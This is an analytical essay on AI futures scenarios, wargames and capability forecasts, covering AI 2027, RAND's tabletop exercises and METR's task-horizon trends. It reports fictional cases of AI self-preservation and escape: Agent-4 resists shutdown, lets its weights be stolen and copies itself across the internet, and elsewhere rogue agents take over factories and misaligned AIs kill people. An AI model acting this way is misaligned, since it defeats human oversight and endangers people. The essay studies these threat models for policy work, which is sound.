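The AI Futures Project later tested its assumption about the industry in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The dates stay the same so that readers can see the effect of these two changes. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and in November 2027 it spreads its own weights across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments. The President has ordered a shutdown by then, but the order no longer contains the danger. Comparing the two stories reveals more about causes than comparing two of the British scenarios, which differ in almost everything. However, the new story also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, so the different outcome can't be attributed to the two main changes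 alone.

A chain of causes lets readers dispute a specific link, but it doesn't show them which links the outcome depends on most. In AI 2027, for instance, OpenBrain's AIs stop reasoning in written English from March 2027 and reason instead in long strings of numbers, called "neuralese". According to an optional box, if AIs kept reasoning in readable English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. Another box says that the plot would still work if Agent-5, which has superhuman powers of persuasion, were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. The two ideas look equally important in the main text, although the first is close to essential and the second is barely needed.

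The story also doesn't show how confident the team was in each claim. Lifland says that on the largest points, such as misalignment and government involvement, they tried to write what they thought most likely, but they then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story. Many of the team put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone close to 50%, and his own estimate is now lower. The story narrates all of this in the present tense, without the probabilities a forecast would include, so the deaths in 2030 seem as certain as the growth of data centres in 2025.

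The footnotes and supplements to *AI 2027* give reasons that the story has no room for. The story has close to a hundred notes before it forks, and the long supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander complained that many people had missed the supplements, which in his view turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. Readers may also infer from them that a model produced the plot, which is only partly right. The team made its computing forecast early and used the results directly in the story. It finished the timeline and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. Lifland says those forecasts helped to space out the milestones but otherwise mainly explained what the team already thought.

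The choice at the end shows readers that the outcome is still open. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, and added the slowdown ending partly to avoid looking too sure of themselves. But the fork makes one vote look decisive, when the slowdown ending also needs a lot of luck. For a while the team tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but they could not come up with believable politics for it. A reader who sees only the vote could conclude that a brief pause is enough. The team did not intend either ending as a recommendation, and kept its proposals for a later scenario, AI 2040. Retellings can also leave out one ending. The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a summary on a sceptics' website, introduces AI 2027 as a story that ultimately leads to human extinction.

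### Thriller or forecast?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, enjoyed the story but wished people would take it less seriously. He called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science", written like a thriller but dressed up with interactive graphs and citations. He also observed that the story shifts to politics when its technical account runs thin, so that readers learn what Agent-3 can do from the President's briefing but not how anyone built it. Marcus goes too far when he says that the story offers no mechanism, since its explanatory boxes describe two specific techniques behind Agent-3. But neither box shows that the techniques would work as well as the plot requires.

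Marcus's main objection concerns probability. He compares the story to the Linda problem, an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman called Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail made the description more convincing but less probable. Marcus then supposes that the story needs eight things to happen, each with a 5% chance. Multiplying these chances gives 0.05<sup>8</sup>, or about 1 in 26 billion.

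Marcus is right about the psychology, but his calculation proves little. The result depends almost entirely on the 5% he assigned to each step, a figure he made up for illustration and thought generous. With 50% for each step the result is 0.4%, and with 80% it is 17%. He also treats the steps as independent for simplicity, but if AI had already automated AI research, the systems that come later in the story would be far more likely. Any sufficiently detailed account of the future has a tiny chance of coming true exactly, even the one that turns out to be right. Multiplying the probabilities of the details does not establish how likely the broad pattern is, which is the important question.

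The AI Futures Project accepts that its task is impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile because being specific exposes gaps that are easy to miss in an abstract argument, and lets people check later who was right. Alexander hoped that a sufficiently specific story would provoke readers who disagreed into publishing their own. Lunt quotes that remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and offers an alternative story. Lifland was disappointed that so few good alternatives followed.

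The group has also bet money on its views. Diego Basch wagered $100 that no AI will reach the group's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, bet that AI 2027 will prove less accurate than "What 2026 looks like". He stands to win $100 or lose $800, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure he will win.

Marcus's label does not quite fit, because the group takes bets on its story and novelists usually don't. But the group has encouraged the confusion by describing its aim in different ways. On its site, the group gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", and the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls the work "a descriptive forecast". When Kokotajlo posted *AI 2027* to an online forum, however, he hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". That is harder to disprove than a forecast, because almost any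 future with powerful AI would resemble the story a little. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario as both a forecast and speculative fiction, which is reasonable as long as the reader keeps track of which parts are which. The dated milestones and multipliers are forecasts that events can test, while the scenes in the White House illustrate pressures that officials might face.

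### A loss without a villain

A few months before he took that bet, Kulveit had published a very different account of how AI could go wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), written with Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that needs no scheming AI and no sudden break. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because these systems could not run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People can vote or take their money elsewhere, but much of their influence comes from being hard to replace. AI that does the same work more cheaply takes that influence away.

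In the economy, competition forces firms to automate, as it did the insurers. As wages shrink, ordinary people have less influence over what gets produced. In culture, AI writes more of what people read and keeps more of them company, and whatever holds attention spreads, whether or not it benefits them. A state that collects its revenue from AI companies and relies on machines for policing and defence has less to fear from voters or strikers. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, people who have lost economic power would need politics to regain it, but the loss also weakens their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become permanent.

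AI 2027 passes through a similar world on the way to its darker ending. By late 2029, leaders still appear to lead and managers to manage, while others live on a luxurious basic income. In the story, this is a calm period before the killing starts, but Kulveit and colleagues would already consider it the catastrophe, even if nobody died. AI 2027 also says little about how people would get there. It covers mass unemployment in about a sentence, with AI managing the change so skilfully that people are happy to lose their jobs. Because the plot depends on a contented public, a reader who wants to understand the economic harm learns almost nothing about it.

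This kind of harm is hard to tell as a story because it lacks most of what AI 2027 is built from, such as a secret to leak or a committee that could have voted the other way. In an invented example, a town council buys an AI system in 2028 to sort objections to building plans, which saves money. By 2031 residents are using AI to write their objections, and thousands arrive every week, so only another AI can read them. By 2035 the councillors still meet and vote, but they approve whatever the system recommends because nobody on the staff could check it. Every decision along the way was sensible, and a writer would struggle to choose the scene in which the councillors lose control.

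A story can concentrate the harm in a single place. *Slopworld 2035*, a story about the dangers of mediocre AI, opens with a corporation that buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of its architects with chatbots. Having clear victims and a culprit makes the story easier to follow. But readers may conclude that the problem is one greedy corporation, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that a more scrupulous owner would have faced the same pressure from competitors.

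The choice of form should therefore depend on how many people's decisions lead to the harm. AI 2027 explains a race well because a few leaders each have a defensible reason not to stop, and the reader can follow their reasoning. Such a race is a systemic risk in the broad sense. When the harm comes from the decisions of thousands of employers and local governments, a general argument explains the cause better, and short stories about particular places can illustrate it. A scenario such as the British government's Transformation Economy falls in between, with dates and consequences but hardly any characters. The generality of *Gradual Disempowerment* has another drawback. It sets no dates, so readers can't test it against what happens in a particular year.

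## What happens in a tabletop exercise about advanced AI?

In a tabletop exercise, the players make the kind of decisions that a written scenario settles in advance, such as how the ten members of the fictional committee in AI 2027 vote. RAND publishes reports on its Infinite Potential series, so outsiders can see how such a game works and what results it produces. Girven counted more than 1,400 player hours by October 2025, with 13 to 14 people in an average two-hour session.

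### A cyberattack in two turns

RAND adapted its "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) format from a method its researchers had developed for defence questions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that used the same crisis and took place over two months, starting in spring 2025.

In each game, 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, where senior US national security officials agree on advice for the President. One player might represent the Treasury and another the State Department. Players need no preparation. RAND asks them to defend their department's interests but not to imitate anyone who has held the post. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set no more than 18 months in the future, and players assume that everything the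 briefing does not mention is as it is today, including American politics and the weak points in the country's infrastructure.

The game opens with an expert briefing the players on attacks against self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other American cities report disruption, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, and the facilitator then guides them through their aims, the options their fictional staffs have drawn up, and the likely consequences.

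All four groups spent much of this turn discussing who was behind the attack, because their response depended on the answer. If it was China, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, the United States would need to work with China at once to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

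The second turn is set a week later. The expert now reports that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. RAND writes both turns in advance, so every group gets this news regardless of what it recommended in the first turn. A group that recommended confronting China would now need Chinese cooperation.

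Every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but none was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In one game, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications that any response would depend on. Two groups debated the public's role without reaching agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a kind of civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

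At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider what they recommended in the first turn. In some sessions the players also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it or reduced the damage. Players who did this discussed building shutdown switches into networked products, and the security and civil rights concerns this raised.

### From conversation to report

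A notetaker records the discussion. After several runs of the same scenario, the RAND analysts who watched compare the notes and write an after-action report. They look for key issues (the judgements on which the players' decisions depended), capabilities the players wished they had, and playbooks (plans that someone should have written beforehand). For Robot Insurgency, they listed seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

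The idea of a shutdown shows how an item gets onto these lists. All four groups wanted to turn off infected or vulnerable machines, but they did not know which machines those were and doubted that the government could turn them off. The government would need help from the companies that made and ran the machines, some of which were abroad. When players asked what infrastructure to disconnect first, the best guide they could find was the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The analysts concluded that the government lacked both the ability to shut down particular systems in cooperation with their makers and a playbook for doing so without cutting people off from services they need.

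The findings depend partly on the notetakers' interpretation, since they record needs that the discussion implies as well as those that players state. The lists of needs also leave out costs. Players asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care without having to say what they would give up to pay for them. A minister could therefore use the report to find gaps, but not to decide which to fill first.

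Smith and colleagues chose to study a crisis meeting because they expect the American government to make most of its AGI policy in response to incidents. They may well be right, but the choice of a crisis affects the results. People who spend two hours in a simulated emergency will think mostly of emergency measures, and they discuss prevention in the time left for backcasting.

### Three more crises

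By November 2026 RAND had published after-action reports on these games, among others:

| Scenario | Report | Runs | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | October 2025 | 6 | China and an American company both seem close to AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | October 2025 | 4 | Uncontrolled AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack |
| Viral Uplift | April 2026 | 10 | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic |
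| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | November 2026 | 26 | Advanced AI severely disrupts the economy |

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on the first of these in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold amounting to AGI and asks for direct government support. The players could not check the technical claims on which both turns depend, so they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself.

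Players who had received the same briefing then gave opposite advice. Some believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain an important advantage, and they favoured aggressive measures that bypassed the usual government procedures. Others worried more about the safety of the technology and would have given up part of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. A count of the recommendations would therefore mostly reflect RAND's choice of players. It is more useful to know which belief divided them, because researchers can study before any crisis whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead.

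In Viral Uplift, several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons while the pandemic spreads. Shenk and colleagues found that the 119 players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes their nature. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. But they agreed that better outbreak surveillance and earlier warning were a priority. A health ministry could act on that without taking a side in either dispute, because early warning would also help against a natural outbreak.

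The economic games come closest to systemic risk in the broad sense. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers too quickly for existing safety nets to cope. The RAND team concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

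The briefing partly explains that near-unanimity. In the scenario, advanced AI causes profound economic disruption, so players who accepted the premise had already accepted something close to mass job losses. Their judgement of the safety nets is better evidence because it concerns institutions that exist today, but it applies to a sudden shock. In the story of the insurers, the damage builds up over several years, and no single week would prompt ministers to meet. To stage that kind of harm in two hours, designers have to compress it into an emergency, and a welfare system that fails in an emergency might manage a slower change.

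RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five exercises with interviews and a literature review to examine what businesses and civil society groups could do about AI risks that governments are unlikely to manage in time. An unusual group of players can distort the findings of such a study less than those of a report that relies on games alone.

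### A race that the players run themselves

Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University, is mainly meant for teaching. It usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) explain its rules in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart showing which AI advances depend on which others. All teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out the combined results. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

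With only two actions, a government that uses one for spying and the other for subsidies cannot also introduce safety rules that turn. More importantly, the teams' moves in Intelligence Rising change what happens next. Players can start a race or call it off, whereas in RAND's games they read about one in their briefing.

Players generally start a race to develop advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the exercise designers' finding that companies end up "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. International agreements also recur, as do doubts about whether they will hold. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

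These conclusions rest on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024. The paper does not count how often each outcome occurred. An interviewer trained in eliciting expert judgement asked the three senior facilitators what they had learned, so the findings are their considered recollections. The rules also encourage a race by giving rival teams a tree of increasingly powerful technologies to develop. But the rules don't require a company to promise safety to a government and then neglect it. The players came up with that themselves, which makes it one of the more interesting results.

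The designers also want to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Gruetzemacher hoped to bring the game to members of the Trump administration to help them see that AI developers need some form of coordination. That is a reasonable aim for a teaching game, but it is also a reason for caution when the designers report that their games show the need for cooperation.

A full game takes four to five hours, and Gruetzemacher says that attempts to make a much shorter version have failed. Online players tend to lose interest or answer their emails. RAND's exercises can finish in two hours, partly because the players sit on one committee and nobody has to work out the result of their moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call these short exercises "decision games" and consider them a good way to collect data or find situations worth exploring in a longer game.

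### A game that feeds a story

The AI Futures Project uses its exercise partly to improve its scenarios, as it did with AI 2027. According to a player's account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the game starts from the pace of AI progress in that scenario. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team then guides the players towards outcomes that may differ from both of the scenario's endings.

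A tabletop exercise is a good source of plot for a scenario writer. A dozen people with conflicting goals will try things that one writer would not have thought of, and the writer can see which plans fail as soon as another player objects. But the exercise is a weak test of the story's main assumption, because players who doubt that AI could speed up its own development so much must set that doubt aside before the first round. If their game ends badly, it shows that the fast takeoff in AI 2027 would be hard to manage, but not whether it will happen.

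Other groups can keep the mechanics and change the subject. Sentient Futures, which works on animal welfare, describes doing this in *agi animals wargame*. The organisers ran the AI 2027 exercise once unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote a scenario about animals. In the Warsaw version, participants spent three hours playing governments, AI companies, livestock producers, funders and journalists, in roles that matched their expertise. The organisers had picked people who might influence the direction of the animal movement, because they wanted to prepare them for decisions they may one day face.

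### Rehearsing the backlash

AI companies also hold exercises, mostly in private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were preparing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

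RAND's players try to end the crisis, while the companies' planners concentrate on what Congress will do afterwards. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the November midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down, but expected this to be difficult. Many members of Congress know little about AI, a slowdown in building data centres could hurt a fragile economy, and nobody can take back open-weight models that people have already downloaded. According to Curi, the work is mainly about educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

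An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed part of this, saying that the company's teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable, but did not mention a public revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. A company that expects a serious accident has good reason to rehearse it, and Congress would probably write better laws if its members understood the technology. But these rehearsals also prepare an interested party to argue its case while everyone else is still working out what happened. Because the exercises are private, outsiders cannot see which responses the planners considered or whether preventing the accident was among them.

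### What a game is evidence of

Games are good at finding gaps. If several former senior officials cannot say who has the authority to shut down a city's delivery robots, there may be a gap in the law, and that matters however unlikely the attack is. Someone still has to check, because the players may not know about an existing plan. The Robot Insurgency players believed that the United States had neither thought through how to respond to such an attack nor built the capabilities to do so. A lawyer or an emergency planner could confirm or refute much of that by reviewing existing powers and plans.

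A game doesn't show how likely its crisis is. Suppose nine groups in ten fail to contain a rogue AI, and real officials would fail as often. The overall risk of an uncontained AI from this route is then 0.9% if the crisis has a 1% chance of happening, and 18% if it has a 20% chance. The game provides only the failure rate, which itself depends on how hard the designers made the problem. Smith and colleagues chose a loss of control for their scenario because the harm could be very large, though they said it was unclear how such a risk might appear.

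Specialists in wargaming generally accept this limit. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes wargames as "a form of synthetic data", since even a well-researched scenario only approximates reality. The paper values games for exposing trade-offs and for examining unlikely events with severe consequences. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the available methods and finds none that reliably predicts the future of AI. Avin, who helped create Intelligence Rising, nevertheless ranks role-plays among the most promising tools, provided they are realistic, draw on several disciplines and use data.

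Results also depend on who is in the room. The four Robot Insurgency groups were very different:

| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Everyone in the fourth game had worked in government, but only one of the twelve players in the third had. The after-action report notes whether players raised a point in one, two or all of the games, but not which ones, so a reader cannot tell whether the warning about compromised telecommunications came from people who had run a real crisis or from junior analysts. The analysts might be right, but their responses are less reliable evidence of how a real committee would behave. Even the officials knew that nobody would die if they were wrong,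 which may have made them bolder than they would be in office.

The designers influence the outcome through the facts they supply and the options the fictional staffs present. A committee that receives four military options and one diplomatic one will probably spend more time discussing force. A facilitator can also influence the outcome by letting one argument run and cutting another short. In a game like Intelligence Rising, the facilitator also decides whether the players' moves succeed. If a team tries to steal a rival's model, the ruling may determine how the rest of the game goes, and a facilitator who expects treaties to fail may let them fail too easily. Some games reduce this problem with a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to rule on the players' moves.

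### What repetition can repair

Repeating a scenario can show whether a result was a fluke. All four Robot Insurgency groups considered cooperation with China vital once they knew about the rogue agents. If only half of all similar groups held that view, the chance of all four holding it would be 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%, so the view is probably common. If 70% held it, the chance would be 24%, so four runs are too few to distinguish a common view from a universal one. Ten runs with the same result would be more informative, because the chance of that at 70% is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%.

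More runs also turn up rarer ideas. If one group in four would notice that the AI had compromised the telephone network, the chance that no group notices is 32% with four games and 6% with ten. When the aim is to find ideas, one mention is enough, because an official can have someone look into the idea without knowing what share of groups would have raised it.

These calculations treat the groups as independent and the games as identical, which is only roughly true. RAND made small changes to the scenario and options between games to sharpen the discussion. The changes probably made the later games better but harder to compare with the earlier ones.

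Some researchers hope to run exercises many more times by having language models play the roles. The CSIS authors favour using generative AI because the US government's wargames tend to be expensive and opaque. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues against relying on such games for policy or crisis response unless they come with a safety case, a documented argument that others can audit. A language model can decide both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result, so its errors become facts in the simulated world. Among other dangers, Matlin warns of rulings that nobody can explain, escalation caused by the rulings themselves, and a failure of strategic imagination. A failure of imagination would be especially damaging here, because a thousand runs won't help find many rare ideas if the players keep having the same ones. For now, Matlin would use open-ended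 wargames to test the AI agents instead.

Repeating an exercise with similar people does not correct any bias in who was invited. Inviting different people helps more, particularly if the organisers report the results for each kind of group. If officials, engineers and trade unionists all find the same gap, it is unlikely to reflect the habits of one profession. If they disagree, as the players in Two Moonshots did, the organisers learn which assumption to investigate. RAND recruited from many agencies and mixed technical experts with other policymakers, but nearly everyone in the Robot Insurgency games came from the American government, think tanks or universities. None of them could say with much authority how the Chinese government would respond to an American request for help.

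Every run has used the same script, so testing how much the script matters requires changing it. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly trace the attack, and possibly with infrastructure that the government has already protected. They may also give players a finished playbook to criticise. Ideally they would randomly assign similar groups to the old and new versions, so that any difference in the results would be unlikely to come from the players. The first four groups were convinced that faster attribution would have helped them choose a response. If groups that know within the hour that a rogue AI is responsible still cannot agree on what to shut down, money for faster attribution might be better spent on shutdown plans.

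## What do scenarios assume about the growth of AI capabilities?

Anyone who writes a scenario about jobs or cyberattacks in 2030 must first decide what AI will be able to do by then. Authors generally assume that AI progress will slow, continue at roughly its recent pace, or accelerate because AI systems take over AI research. The British government's 2026 set of scenarios covers all three possibilities, while AI 2027 follows only the third. In RAND's games, the players simply learn that powerful AI has arrived.

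### Why progress might slow, continue or accelerate

Progress would slow if developers ran short of something they need. In Slow Burn, one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, computing power runs short after 2028, current designs reach their limits, and developers cannot find enough good data on specialised work. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict interrupts the supply of chips. Such shortages are plausible because the inputs have grown so fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. After four more years at that rate, training runs would be 256 to 1,296 times as large and would need correspondingly more money and electricity.

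Data could run out sooner. Training sets have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, and the public stock of human-written text may not last until 2030. But developers can also improve the text they have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer designs. Their models used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold for high-impact models, so the result may not hold at the frontier. If it does, a shortage of new text would slow progress less than the amount of text alone would imply, at least until developers run out of ways to select and clean text.

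In scenarios of steady progress, developers need no breakthrough. They keep enlarging their training runs, finding more efficient algorithms and building better tools around their models. In the British version, AI even automates a large part of AI research, but with diminishing returns, because computing power and good data increasingly limit the pace. Progress can therefore look steady even when much of the research is automated. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that, in the real world, developers may need to hand more research to AI just to keep progress at its current speed.

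Acceleration comes from a feedback loop like the one in AI 2027, in which each AI helps build a better one. The Government Office for Science thinks that fully automating this loop would probably require AI to produce original ideas and master work whose quality is hard to check. Otherwise, human decisions would become the slowest step in a highly automated laboratory.

### What a multiplier of 4 means

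At an AI R&D multiplier of 4, three months of research yield 12 months of ordinary progress. AI 2027 puts the multiplier at 50 in September 2027, when one week would yield almost a year of ordinary progress. If each multiplier in the story held until the next milestone, 2027 would contain 248 months of ordinary progress, or more than twenty years. Of those months, 200 would come from September through December, so the drama of the plot depends heavily on the multiplier of 50.

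The multiplier applies only to progress on algorithms. AI also improves because companies buy more chips, and an AI research assistant does not speed up chip production, at least at first. If algorithms and chips normally contribute equally, a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 times as fast, so three months yield seven and a half months of progress instead of twelve.

Faster programming also doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments still take time to run. If a researcher spends five weeks of a ten-week project writing code and five waiting for experiments, AI that writes the code ten times faster would cut the project to five and a half weeks, a multiplier of 1.8. Even instant code would only raise the multiplier to 2. The table shows how much the multiplier depends on the time spent waiting.

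| Share of project spent waiting for experiments | Multiplier if coding is 10 times faster | Multiplier if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Real companies show a similar gap. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. Treating the eightfold figure as an AI R&D multiplier would therefore greatly overstate the speedup.

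AI could also shorten the waiting time. If it chose experiments so well that the researcher needed only half as many, the five weeks of waiting would fall to two and a half. With coding ten times faster, the whole project would then take three weeks, a multiplier of 3.3 from the same number of chips. Once coding is this fast, a laboratory gains more from better judgement about what to test than from further speeding up the coding. Scenario authors who expect a fast takeoff are mostly assuming that AI will acquire that judgement.

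### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

Many forecasts of when the loop will start rely on METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

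The British report's figures, 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, imply a much faster rise. The horizon grew 180-fold in 23 months, which means it doubled about every 3.1 months. The report's annex, however, still gives a doubling time of seven months.

METR's own estimates lie in between for recent models. In 2025 it already saw signs of a doubling every four months. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and *METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary, puts the resulting doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. A fitted trend uses every model, whereas the British calculation uses two, so an unusually weak model at the start or a strong one at the end changes it a lot. The choice matters more the further ahead one looks:

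| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2026, starting from 4 minutes in March 2024 | Horizon in December 2030, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 39 minutes | About 2 working years |
| 3.5 months | 6 hours | About 580 working years |
| 3.1 months | 12 hours | About 2,900 working years |

The seven-month trend clearly failed over these two years. But the figures at the bottom right are hardly forecasts, because nobody can time a person on a 580-year task, and long before that point it would be more useful to ask whether the AI can do a whole job.

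The fast trend may not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems that a computer can mark. Companies rapidly increased this kind of training until it rivalled the older kind, in which models learn to predict text. Once the two are level, the extra speed could disappear, leaving a one-time gain of less than a year over the earlier trend.

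The measure also makes AI look more useful at work than it is, for two reasons. It requires AI to succeed only half the time, which is not enough for most jobs, and its tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written code that passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. A scenario writer who turns a 12-hour horizon into "AI does a day and a half of an employee's work" has not considered whether anyone would accept the result.

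### The model behind AI 2027, and its replacement

AI 2027 used task length to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. It gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling in task length takes about 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, the pseudonymous writer titotal criticized this choice in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite no matter where it began. If a superhuman coder needs ten doublings, an increase of about a thousandfold, it arrives after 29 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, the coder would need twenty doublings and arrive after 40 months, whereas the extra ten would add 45 months if every doubling took 4.5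 months. AI's present ability, the one thing METR had measured, therefore hardly affected the answer. titotal also complained that the curve fitted past data poorly and that a graph the team had circulated did not show the curve in its model.

Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model and its description, but defended the general shape of the curve. They argued that if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite on some date, and steady doubling would never make it infinite. This is a good argument that the doublings must speed up at some point, but it gives no reason to think that they had already begun to do so in 2025, or that each would take 10% less time than the last.

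The model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 put full automation of coding a few years later than its previous model had, mainly because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. The team moved its dates earlier in April 2026, and slightly earlier again in August. By then it described reliance on task length as a serious weakness, since nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would need to handle and people disagree about the shape of the trend in task length. titotal had made much the same criticism a year before.

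The team's preferred method now starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift was 2 in mid-2026, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

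This version responds to evidence in a way the old one did not. If uplift in mid-2026 was really 1.2, near the top of what a METR study of programmers found, the excess starts at 0.2 and the date moves to spring 2029. METR thought its figures were probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo also relied on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, which people judge poorly. In an earlier METR experiment, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

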